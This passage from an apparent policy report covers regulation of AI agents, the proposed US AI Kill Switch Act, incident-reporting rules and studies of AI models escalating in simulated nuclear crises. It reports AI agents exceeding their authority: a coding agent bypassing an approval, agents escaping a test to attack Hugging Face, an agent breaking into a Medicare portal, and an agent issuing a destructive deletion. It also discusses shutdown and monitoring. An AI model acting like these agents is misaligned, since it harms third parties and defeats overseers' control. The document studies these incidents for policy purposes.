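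FINRA executive Greg Ruppert later listed "trade execution agents" among the types of AI agent that brokers were beginning to explore. He says in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that they analyse the market, devise strategies and carry out trades with varying amounts of human oversight. These agents do far more than the mutual fund's program in 2010, which only decided how fast to sell.

*Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) on 24 November, sets out the regulator's expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. A financial firm and its senior managers remain responsible for meeting their regulatory obligations when they use agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). Technology companies may also need to follow financial rules if their agents arrange loans, make payments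 or invest for consumers, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). A general assistant like Alice's might therefore come under financial regulation once it starts paying her bills, so a regulator would have a company to deal with before anything went wrong.

The Bank of England is more concerned about agents reacting to each other. Its Financial Policy Committee warned in November 2026 that agents could worsen price swings and make cash harder to obtain if many of them responded to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Committee member Jonathan Hall also said that trading agents might collude, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). Wharton School researchers found in a simulation that programs could manipulate prices without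 communicating, by responding repeatedly to each other's trades. This would be difficult to address under competition law, which usually depends on an agreement between companies.

So far, few firms let agents trade by themselves. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 80% of firms used AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades within a year. These percentages are approximate because only about 100 firms responded, and they described their own practices. The figures appear in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites the Financial Times. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own.

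The survey also found a weakness that trading limits would not fix. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, but only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about safety. If a supplier's faulty update made 50 firms underestimate their risks on the same morning, each firm's orders could stay within its limits while the combined orders pushed the market down. The exchange could still pause trading, but the firms would have the same faulty software when trading resumed.

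## The AI Kill Switch Act: the power to stop an agent

No US law requires the largest AI developers to be able to stop their models. When the Commerce Department wanted to restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026, it used an export rule. In July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would create a specific power to stop AI agents.

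### What the bill would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from an AI system they offer to customers, if the system was developed with more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. At $3 an hour per chip, $100 million pays for 20,000 chips running for about 70 days. A company that builds its product on somebody else's model could also qualify, so the bill might cover the maker of a large coding tool. The bill would exempt personal, academic and non-commercial uses. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), would update the definitions every year.

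Within 90 days of enactment, DHS would have to write rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. DHS would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as throttling (slowing the model or giving it less computing power), disabling one ability, or moving customers to an earlier version. The bill doesn't require anyone to test the switch. Knight Capital had a formal limit that failed to stop any trades, so regular drills seem an obvious addition.

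The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, who would not have to agree. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (automatically collected records of its operation), notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would verify compliance and report to Congress.

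The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations connected with an emergency order. For the smallest company covered, $20 million is about 15 days' revenue from the model. For a company earning $50 billion a year, it is about three and a half hours' revenue. The Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene, which would probably worry a company of that size more than the fine.

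### Which incidents would count

The Secretary could issue an order only after a "covered incident" had occurred. Unintended conduct by an AI system counts if it kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage. Some incidents count even if they cause no damage, for example when a system interferes with a lawful shutdown, hides its actions from a monitor, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss of control. Read literally, that definition covers some fairly minor events, and might include the coding agent that bypassed the head of engineering's approval to release a bug fix.

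The definition also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began during a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. DHS could argue that the exemption ended when the agents left their controlled environment, but the bill requires such an environment only for red-teaming and doesn't define "other structured testing".

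The June episode is also a poor fit for the bill, because it concerned a way for users to bypass a model's safeguards, not a system out of control. Yet the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill addresses the problems behind both incidents. The sponsors could close the first gap by ending the exemption as soon as a system gets outside its test environment.

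### Where the bill stands

In late November 2026 the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If that fails, he will be in a stronger position to reintroduce it, because House Democrats have elected him caucus chair and their party will control both chambers. However, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump threatened before the midterm elections to veto Democratic legislation.

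In September, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass a similar bill in the Senate that would have required AI developers to install a shutdown mechanism, but fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it. Paul argued that senators should hear from the industry and debate the rules before regulating it, which is more a case for hearings than a case against a shutdown mechanism (Fox News, *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026).

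### Stopping an agent in four settings

A switch works best when the model runs on the developer's own computers. An agent calls the model at each step to decide what to do, so it can't plan any further once the model is shut off. Anthropic received the June directive at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). About seven hours later, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company had disabled both models.

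The directive restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need such checks. Switching the models back on took much longer than switching them off. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that general access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order, and customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for a separate step.

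Stopping the model doesn't restore a deleted file or recall an email. The task may also continue if the customer has set the agent to switch to a rival's model when the first is unavailable. Throttling can be enough when the harm takes several steps. If an agent takes 30 steps a minute, a five-step mistake takes ten seconds. At three steps a minute, it takes 100 seconds, which gives a supervisor some chance to intervene. Throttling would not have stopped PocketOS's single deletion command.

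When an agent runs on a customer's systems, the customer can usually act fastest. Someone watching the agent can end the program in seconds and cancel its passwords in minutes. The developer can cut off the account, but may not know what the agent is doing at the time. If the agent is stopped after moving 6,000 of a hospital's 10,000 patient records, staff have to work out which system holds which record. They also need to look for anything the agent left behind, such as a program scheduled to run every night or a new account with its own password, because these can keep working without the model.

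The Kill Switch Act would not require customers to prepare for any of this. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Mike Lawler and Josh Gottheimer, would do more to help them prepare. Giella reports that it would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking agents, verifying who built them and revoking their access.

Nobody can switch off every copy of an open-weight model. The developer can take down its download page within minutes, but a copy on someone else's computer works without any connection to the developer. The person running that copy can stop it at once. If that person is the attacker and rents the computer from a cloud company, the company could stop it, but only after somebody traces the agent there, which might take days. If 10,000 people have copies and the authorities persuade 99% of them to delete the files, the remaining 100 can still run the model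 and pass it on.

A developer that only publishes weights might fall outside the bill, because the bill covers companies that provide access through a hosted service or something similar. DHS could consider how companies release weights when it updates the definitions, but no definition can give a developer control over copies held by others. Lieu has mostly argued for the bill by pointing to models whose developers keep the weights to themselves. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) bases its case for urgency on hacks by these "closed-weight models".

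Stopping an agent also doesn't stop work it has already handed to other services. In the running-club example, Company W's agent would still have made the folder public if Alice's assistant had stopped one second after asking for help. Each service has to cancel its own part, and the time available varies. Railway now allows 48 hours to cancel a deletion, and a shop may accept a cancellation until it ships the goods, but an instant bank transfer can be final within seconds. An order for paper may still bind the office that owned the agent after the agent is stopped.

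Nobody can cancel anything until they know which services the agent contacted, so the handover logs that Srinivasan proposed would be useful in an emergency as well as in court. The bill would require the developer to notify its users and operators, but not the services their agents had passed work to.

### When the order is wrong

A shutdown could do more damage than the incident that led to it. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that businesses relying on a model would struggle to keep operating. A firm can wait a few days for its writing assistant to return, but a hospital that uses the same model to schedule surgery or check prescriptions may not be able to, especially if it no longer has staff who know how to do this work without the model.

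Suppose DHS faces 20 alarming incidents in a year. One of them will become a $3 billion disaster unless somebody intervenes, but officials can't tell which. Shutting the model down for five days each time would cost its users $50 million a day, or $5 billion in total, which is more than the disaster would cost. Throttling it for the same periods would cost $5 million a day, or $500 million in total, which is worthwhile if it gives people enough time to find the real problem.

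Lieu (2026) argues in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* that the bill's logic is to "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". The bill's text requires less than that. An order must be "proportionate", but DHS only has to consider a graduated system when it writes the rules. The explicit instruction to consider disruption to critical infrastructure also applies to the rules, not to individual orders. A developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The hospital cannot make this request, and the bill offers it no compensation if the order was a mistake.

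Lieu's better reply is that the government already shuts models down, but with a worse tool. The export rule gave officials no options between doing nothing and the June shutdown. He also compares the proposed power to recalls of food, toys and cars. That comparison supports giving somebody the authority, but it does little to address users' dependence on the system being shut down, since most people can keep driving a recalled car until it is repaired. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that developers who can stop their agents will win customers in riskier markets. Hospitals might well prefer such a developer if it also had a tested backup for them.

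### When the order is an abuse

A government could use the same power to punish a company it dislikes or to help a competitor. The bill requires a covered incident, a report to Congress and, if the company asks, review by a federal appeals court. The headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) therefore overstates the case when it warns that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". But the bill defines lost control so broadly that an official would have many incidents to act on. The first appeal goes to the person who issued the order, and the order has no expiry date.

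The June episode shows why the procedure matters. Anthropic complained that the directive gave no specifics about the security concern, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but outsiders couldn't judge the dispute without the government's reasons. The company still supports a power to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process.

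The Kill Switch Act would be closer to that than the export rule was, but an official who found the new procedure inconvenient could still use the export rule. Making each order expire after a week unless a court extended it would reduce the danger of abuse without delaying the first response.

### A switch needs someone to notice the trouble

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates objects that AI systems can't yet "autonomously grab computers" and resist being turned off, and says policymakers should require monitoring instead. The Hugging Face break-in partly supports him. OpenAI stopped its tests on the day it connected them to the attack, but that was nine days after the break-in began, so a faster switch would have saved very little time. Models are becoming harder to monitor, though.

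But companies need both monitoring and shutdown, since an alert is of little use to a company that can't act on it. A developer also can't easily build a reliable switch during an emergency. The weakness of the bill's emergency power is that a person has to recognise the incident, consult two other officials and write an order. That might take hours, which is quick enough for a campaign of break-ins lasting several days but far too slow for a deletion that takes nine seconds.

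### How soon must a developer report?

Incident reports can help regulators notice problems that affect several companies. California's SB 53 has required these reports since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will require them from January 2027. The federal bill would add another duty.

| Law | Deadline | When the time starts | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
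| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident | State emergency office; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | $1m per violation |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred | State of New York | $1m for a first violation |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | 15 days | The developer becomes aware of the incident | DHS | $2m a day |

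If OpenAI's discovery on 20 July had started these periods, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July and a 15-day deadline on 4 August. Neither would have helped Hugging Face during the attack, because the periods start only when the developer becomes aware of the incident. Such a rule can give a company a reason not to look for incidents, unless the law also requires monitoring.

The definitions may matter more than the deadlines. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that exposes data would have to qualify another way, for example if the model deceived its developer to get around controls and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Most of the losses that agents have caused so far, including PocketOS's, would not be reportable.

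Congress may also limit what states can require. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers. In November Trahan published an outline that would keep state laws with stronger protections, but no new bill text had appeared by the end of the month. Lieu says he would reject a federal standard that prevented states from going further.

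### Reports and logs as evidence

A report can help someone seeking damages establish when a company knew about a danger. Suppose a developer reports in March that its agents have used strangers' passwords, and in June they do it again to another business. The developer would then find it very hard to argue that the June intrusion was unforeseeable. Reports can also record near misses like OpenAI's on 8 May.

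The victim first has to find out that the report exists. The federal bill would exempt nonpublic information in these reports from freedom-of-information requests, and California also keeps its reports out of public records. Confidentiality probably makes companies more candid with regulators. It shouldn't prevent a claimant from demanding the company's records during a lawsuit, but the claimant needs enough facts to start one. A duty to notify the people harmed, like the duty in many data-breach laws, would solve this problem without making the whole report public.

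A company may delete its logs long before anyone brings a claim. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period for customers' data when it launched Fable 5. If a company deleted its logs after 30 days and a victim of identity theft took 40 days to trace the leak to the company's agent, the best evidence would be gone. US companies generally have to preserve evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. But in federal court, a judge can tell a jury to presume lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. Routine deletion before anyone complains usually brings no such penalty. A requirement to report within 72 hours or 15 days would force the company to recognise the incident while it still had the records, and make it harder to call later deletion innocent.

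The Kill Switch Act would require preservation only after an emergency order, so it would not help with the many incidents that never lead to one. A duty that began with the incident report would cover more incidents at little extra cost. Preserved weights would allow the repeat experiments that the English taskforce suggested for proving causation, but an expert would also need the agent's instructions, tools and command record, all of which may be held by the business that deployed the agent. Staff who stop an agent by deleting the rented computer it runs on may delete that record too, so they should copy it first whenever the danger allows a few minutes' delay.

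## Nuclear crisis simulations and a breached government portal: escalation between states

No one can order two governments to stop escalating a crisis the way a government can order a company to stop an agent. Researchers have studied the danger of escalation by having AI models play national leaders in simulated wars. Those simulations concern the advice leaders might get from AI. A real break-in at an Australian government portal in June 2026 raised the separate question of what leaders might conclude when they find a private company's agent in their systems.

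### Twenty-one simulated crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, set three AI models against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once. One fictional country had more nuclear warheads than its rival (1,944 against 347) but fewer army divisions (16 against 140).

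On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action in secret. The action did not have to match the announcement. Both sides' actions took effect at the same time, so neither could wait to see what the other did.

The models chose from 30 actions. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. Eleven used diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure. The other ten were nuclear, from an announcement that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a number that the models couldn't see. The mildest nuclear action was 125, the first actual strike was 450 and all-out nuclear war was 1,000. The side with the higher number gained territory, and a large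 enough lead ended the game. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

No model chose a concession in any game. Nuclear moves rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of nuclear-level actions. For actions at 450 or above, the paper gives two lower figures, 14% and 18%.

### What the 95% and 86% figures count

Reports of the study differ on what happened in 95% of the games. Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *LLMs used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of AI war games* both reported that the models decided to use nuclear weapons. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), opens with threats in 95% of scenarios and later quotes Payne on strikes in 95%. Both figures are in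 the paper, which counts threats and strikes separately and finds each in 20 of the 21 games.

| What happened at least once in the game | Games | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| One side or both made a nuclear signal (125 or higher) | 21 | 100% |
| Both sides made a nuclear signal | 20 | 95% |
| A side reached what the paper calls "tactical use" (450 or higher) | 20 | 95% |
| A side reached a strategic nuclear threat (850 or higher) | 16 | 76% |
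| A side reached all-out nuclear war (1,000) | 3 | 14% |

The label "tactical use" is misleading because it covers every action from 450 upwards, including two, at 850 and 950, that are only threats against cities. A game could therefore count as tactical use without a nuclear strike, so at most 95% of games included one. The only game that didn't count as tactical use was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond the mildest nuclear signal in 40 turns.

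The figure also counts games rather than decisions, so a single action by one side is enough for a game to count, however many turns the game lasts. According to a LessWrong post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, the paper's own chart shows that even the most aggressive model chose actions at or above a tactical strike at most 11% of the time. A headline saying that AI uses nuclear weapons 95% of the time therefore greatly overstates how often the models chose to use them.

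The 86% figure means that 18 of the 21 games had at least one accidental escalation. Payne built these accidents into the software. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the software had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more severe. The chance depended on how the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. Only the side that had the accident learned that the escalation was accidental.

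The 86% therefore mostly reflects a rule of the game. The paper counts 268 nuclear-level actions that had a following turn, or about 13 per game. If each action has a 10% chance of an accident, the chance of at least one in 13 actions is roughly 75%. At 15% per action, it is about 88%. The LessWrong post adds that accidents only ever made things worse, and that they produced two of the three all-out nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of those two games and a set of tactical strikes in the other, while Gemini chose the third war deliberately.

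The models did control how they responded to accidents, and their responses are more worrying than the 86% figure. Payne's software prompted them to consider explaining an accident to the other side. None ever did, and they interpreted their opponents' accidents as deliberate aggression.

### Older models, human experts and newer tests

An earlier experiment found escalation in much weaker models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight fictional nations interacting over 14 simulated days. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, with a single model running all eight nations in each simulation. Each nation could choose among 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers sorted the actions by severity and combined them into an escalation score to compare models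 and track each conflict from day to day.

All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly, and most did so even when the game began without conflict. The nations tended to build up their arms in response to each other. In rare cases, one used nuclear weapons.

Neither Payne nor Rivera and colleagues compared their models with people playing the same game. Some of the researchers from the 2024 experiment made that comparison in a wargame at Stanford's Hoover Institution, where teams of national security experts, 107 people in all, faced a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The researchers then asked models to simulate the teams. The models and the experts broadly agreed on strategy, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant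 difference. The simulated team members also agreed with each other far too easily, which is a serious flaw in a stand-in for a national security team because real advisers can talk a leader out of a bad idea.

Two studies from August 2026 tested newer models, though neither repeated Payne's tournament. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to choose a course of action in 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models the last move of a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons and launching them guaranteed victory. Five launched in most runs, whatever the circumstances.

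GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, which makes it possible to compare the tests while keeping the model the same.

| Test | What GPT-5.2 had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Play a long game against another leader | Reached 450 or higher in 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, with a fixed last turn | Reached 450 or higher in 8 of 8 games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Answer one question with five options | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
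| Touchent | Make the last move, with no possible retaliation | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs |

The rows measure different things, but the results vary too widely to say that GPT-5.2 has a single tendency to use or avoid nuclear weapons. Newer models have since surpassed all the models in these tests.

### Why the models escalate

Researchers have suggested several reasons why models escalate, and the evidence for them varies. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the texts that models learn from. Classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and far less has been written about how to accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing them, while officials' private doubts rarely reach the internet.

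This is plausible but hard to test, since AI companies don't publish their training data. Touchent provides some indirect support. Given the same English prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English, but in only 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Japanese writing about the atomic bombings might explain the difference. However, no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki, and five of the nine models showed no effect of language.

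Some of the models' reasoning about deterrence in Payne's games came from the instructions Payne gave them. The models often wrote that backing down would invite challenges elsewhere, but several of the scenarios already included this idea, for example in a warning that allies would defect to the rival if their leader looked weak.

The evidence that deadlines increase escalation is stronger, but Payne's deadline scenarios were also more alarming, which weakens his comparison. In one, he told the models that they would face certain destruction if they didn't act first, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Touchent's test is better controlled because its versions differ mainly in which side is ahead in the final round. In English, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when its side was ahead or level, but launched in 90% of runs when it was losing. This suggests that approaching certain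 defeat matters more than the deadline itself.

Misread signals made Payne's games worse. Once Claude escalated past the mildest nuclear levels, most of its actions went further than it had announced, and Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time. GPT-5.2 had the opposite reputation, and in one game Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would use only conventional forces on the same turn that GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign. Two governments relying on similar models could misjudge each other in the same way, and each misjudgement could provoke the next, much as trading programs reacted to each other in the 2010 flash crash.

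The design of the game probably explains much of the rest. The side that escalated further gained territory, territory decided the winner, and deaths did not affect the score. These rules gave a model playing to win good reason to escalate and no reason to concede. Jensen and colleagues used questions that had no winner, and nuclear use almost disappeared.

### Does a game without victims tell us anything?

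Panda and Reddie object that these games provide data about language models, not about how human leaders behave in a crisis. The games may not even show how models behave outside a game. When Touchent asked models directly about launching a nuclear strike, several refused to answer, and Claude Sonnet was particularly likely to. Touchent got answers by presenting the decision as a move in an academic game. A model's decision to sacrifice an imaginary city may therefore be poor evidence of the advice it would give a real defence ministry.

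Rivera and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by telling their models that the actions would have real consequences and never mentioning a simulation. The models still escalated, but they may have treated nations named after colours as fictional anyway.

In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne replies that the research matters even though "no one's handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT". Models are starting to advise human strategists, and he expects them to contribute to lower-level combat decisions soon. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that xAI had agreed to let the US military use its model, Grok, in classified systems. Military planners also run exercises and wargames constantly, so they may well present their questions as part of one, which makes models less likely to refuse.

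The inconsistency between runs is more useful to know about than the percentages, which are poor forecasts of what a model would recommend in a real crisis. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24% of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, a leader who asks once has a 20% chance of seeing that recommendation and will not know that the model usually recommends something else.

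### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, the agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The PocketOS agent had escalated in the same way.

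Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent took both public and non-public files. It also read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records, personal information or passwords, or deleted anything. The direct damage seems to have been small.

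The delay caused more anger than the damage did. Information Age used documents that the government released to parliament in November, and these give a fairly exact timeline.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---:|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date, after reviewing old runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency behind Medicare, keeps for tips from the public | 83 |
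| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint about OpenAI's delay. The criticism is fair, especially of the 29 days after OpenAI had recorded the incident. But Australian agencies then took nine days to get the news from an inbox to the prime minister's office. The messages show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

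Australia set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by government agencies. The incident also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law, which it plans to introduce in 2027. A claim for damages would be worth much less to Australia than these measures, because the loss it could prove may be little more than the cost of the investigation and repairs.

### Mistaking a company's agent for a state's

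Australia and the United States are close allies, so a misunderstanding between them was unlikely to become dangerous. A similar breach could be more dangerous if a Chinese company's agent entered the US health department, or an American company's agent entered a Russian ministry. Investigators would see someone listing files, reading settings and testing whether they could write to the server, and a foreign intelligence service might begin the same way. The traffic might come from rented computers in a third country and contain nothing that identifies the company.

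OpenAI might not be able to clear up the confusion either. If Australian officials had spotted the intruder on 19 June and asked OpenAI that day whether it was responsible, it could have truthfully answered that it knew of no such incident. It seems to have found out only weeks later, when it reviewed old runs. Similarly, in July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unknown party four days before OpenAI recognised the attackers as its own agents.

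Officials have made this kind of mistake before. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into US military computers. Some officials suspected Iraq, but the culprits were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had helped them.

Stray agents could make such mistakes more common by reducing the share of intrusions that foreign governments are behind. Suppose a country finds 100 serious intrusions into its ministries each year, and foreign governments are behind 70 of them. If private companies' agents add another 50 that look the same, foreign governments are behind only 70 of 150, or 47%. An official who still assumes 70% will blame a foreign government too readily. That error would be most dangerous on a network that carries nuclear warnings or orders, because an intrusion there could look like preparation for an attack.

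### When a state answers for a private agent

International law doesn't make a state responsible for everything its companies do. The International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which courts often treat as a guide to existing law, attribute conduct to a state only in certain situations. The table applies the main situations to AI agents.

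| The state is responsible if | Example with an agent |
|---|---|
| One of its own bodies acts, even against instructions | A spy agency's agent enters a hospital system that it was told to avoid |
| A company acts while using public powers that the law gave it | A contractor that runs border checks sends its agent into a foreign database |
| A company acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | A ministry hires a company to copy another country's tax records |
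| The state adopts the conduct as its own | A government praises a company's break-in and takes over the operation |

The first row rules out the excuse that a state's agent "went rogue", just as it rules out the excuse that an official on duty exceeded orders.

The third row is the most disputed. In *Nicaragua v United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice required "effective control" over the particular operation, so funding and training rebels did not make the United States legally responsible for all their acts. In *Prosecutor v Tadić* (1999), a tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, but the Court kept its own test in 2007. Merely regulating an AI company or buying its products would not meet either test. Nothing published about the Medicare break-in suggests that the US government ordered or directed it, so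 the break-in was very probably not an act of the United States in law.

A state may still have a duty to stop others from using its territory to harm its neighbours. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), mines in Albanian waters had damaged British warships. The International Court of Justice did not decide who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. Many governments, including those of France and Germany, think a similar duty applies to computer networks. Britain and the United States have doubted that such a duty is binding for networks, and norms that United Nations members endorsed in 2015 treat it as voluntary.

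Even if the duty applies, it depends on what the government knew. The US government had no obvious reason to know about the agent on 19 June. After the Hugging Face disclosure in July, it knew that a US company's agents could break out of their tests, and each later incident makes it harder to claim ignorance. Supporters of the duty usually also require serious harm, and a few files from a statistics portal would not meet that requirement. The argument would be much stronger if a government did nothing despite knowing that a company's agents were repeatedly entering foreign hospitals' computer systems.

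International law allows countermeasures, such as suspending a treaty obligation, only against a state that has broken its duties. If a country blames the wrong state, its countermeasures are unlawful even if the mistake was honest. This gives officials a reason to wait for evidence, but they may give it little weight if they believe a larger attack is coming.

### Human control, advance notice and hotlines

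Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. In 2023 Ted Lieu, the congressman behind the AI Kill Switch Act, also proposed a law to require human oversight of US launch decisions.

These promises are valuable. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. In Payne's simulations, the models treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate.

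But a promise about who makes the final decision doesn't cover the information that person receives. Rivera and colleagues warn that leaders may come to follow an AI adviser's proposals with little thought, which would in practice leave the software in charge. A leader with ten minutes to decide can't check how a model reached its assessment. Governments could reduce this risk quite cheaply by asking a model the same question several times, changing the order of the options, and showing leaders how often the answers differ. The options should include concessions, even if models rarely choose them.

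Advance notice could prevent some false alarms. A 1988 agreement requires Washington and Moscow to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching long-range ballistic missiles. AI companies could similarly tell governments when they plan hacking tests and which network addresses they will use. That would help with tests like those that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It would have done little for Australia. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) also describes the agent's task as health research, which nobody would think to announce to a foreign government. For ordinary tasks, the verifiable agent identities Srinivasan proposed would be more useful.

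A notice also has to reach the right person. Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket it launched in January 1995, but the message never reached the radar operators. They thought the rocket might be an American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before the alarm passed. OpenAI's email to Australia sat in a public inbox for almost 36 hours. Each government could name a single office, staffed at night, to receive such warnings from foreign companies.

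Crisis hotlines let governments ask what happened before they retaliate. The United States and the Soviet Union set up theirs in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis showed how slowly messages travelled between them. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use similar links for serious computer incidents. A hotline helps only if the person who answers can find out what happened, and on 19 June even OpenAI doesn't seem to have known. Governments would need a contact at each large developer who can search the logs of running agents within an hour. The reporting deadlines in US law are too slow for this.

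Liability may discourage companies from making that call. A quick admission helps to calm a crisis, but it also gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. Legislators could bar claimants from using a company's first emergency warning as proof of fault, while leaving the logs behind it available to the courts. Companies could then speak early with little legal risk, and victims would still have the evidence they need.
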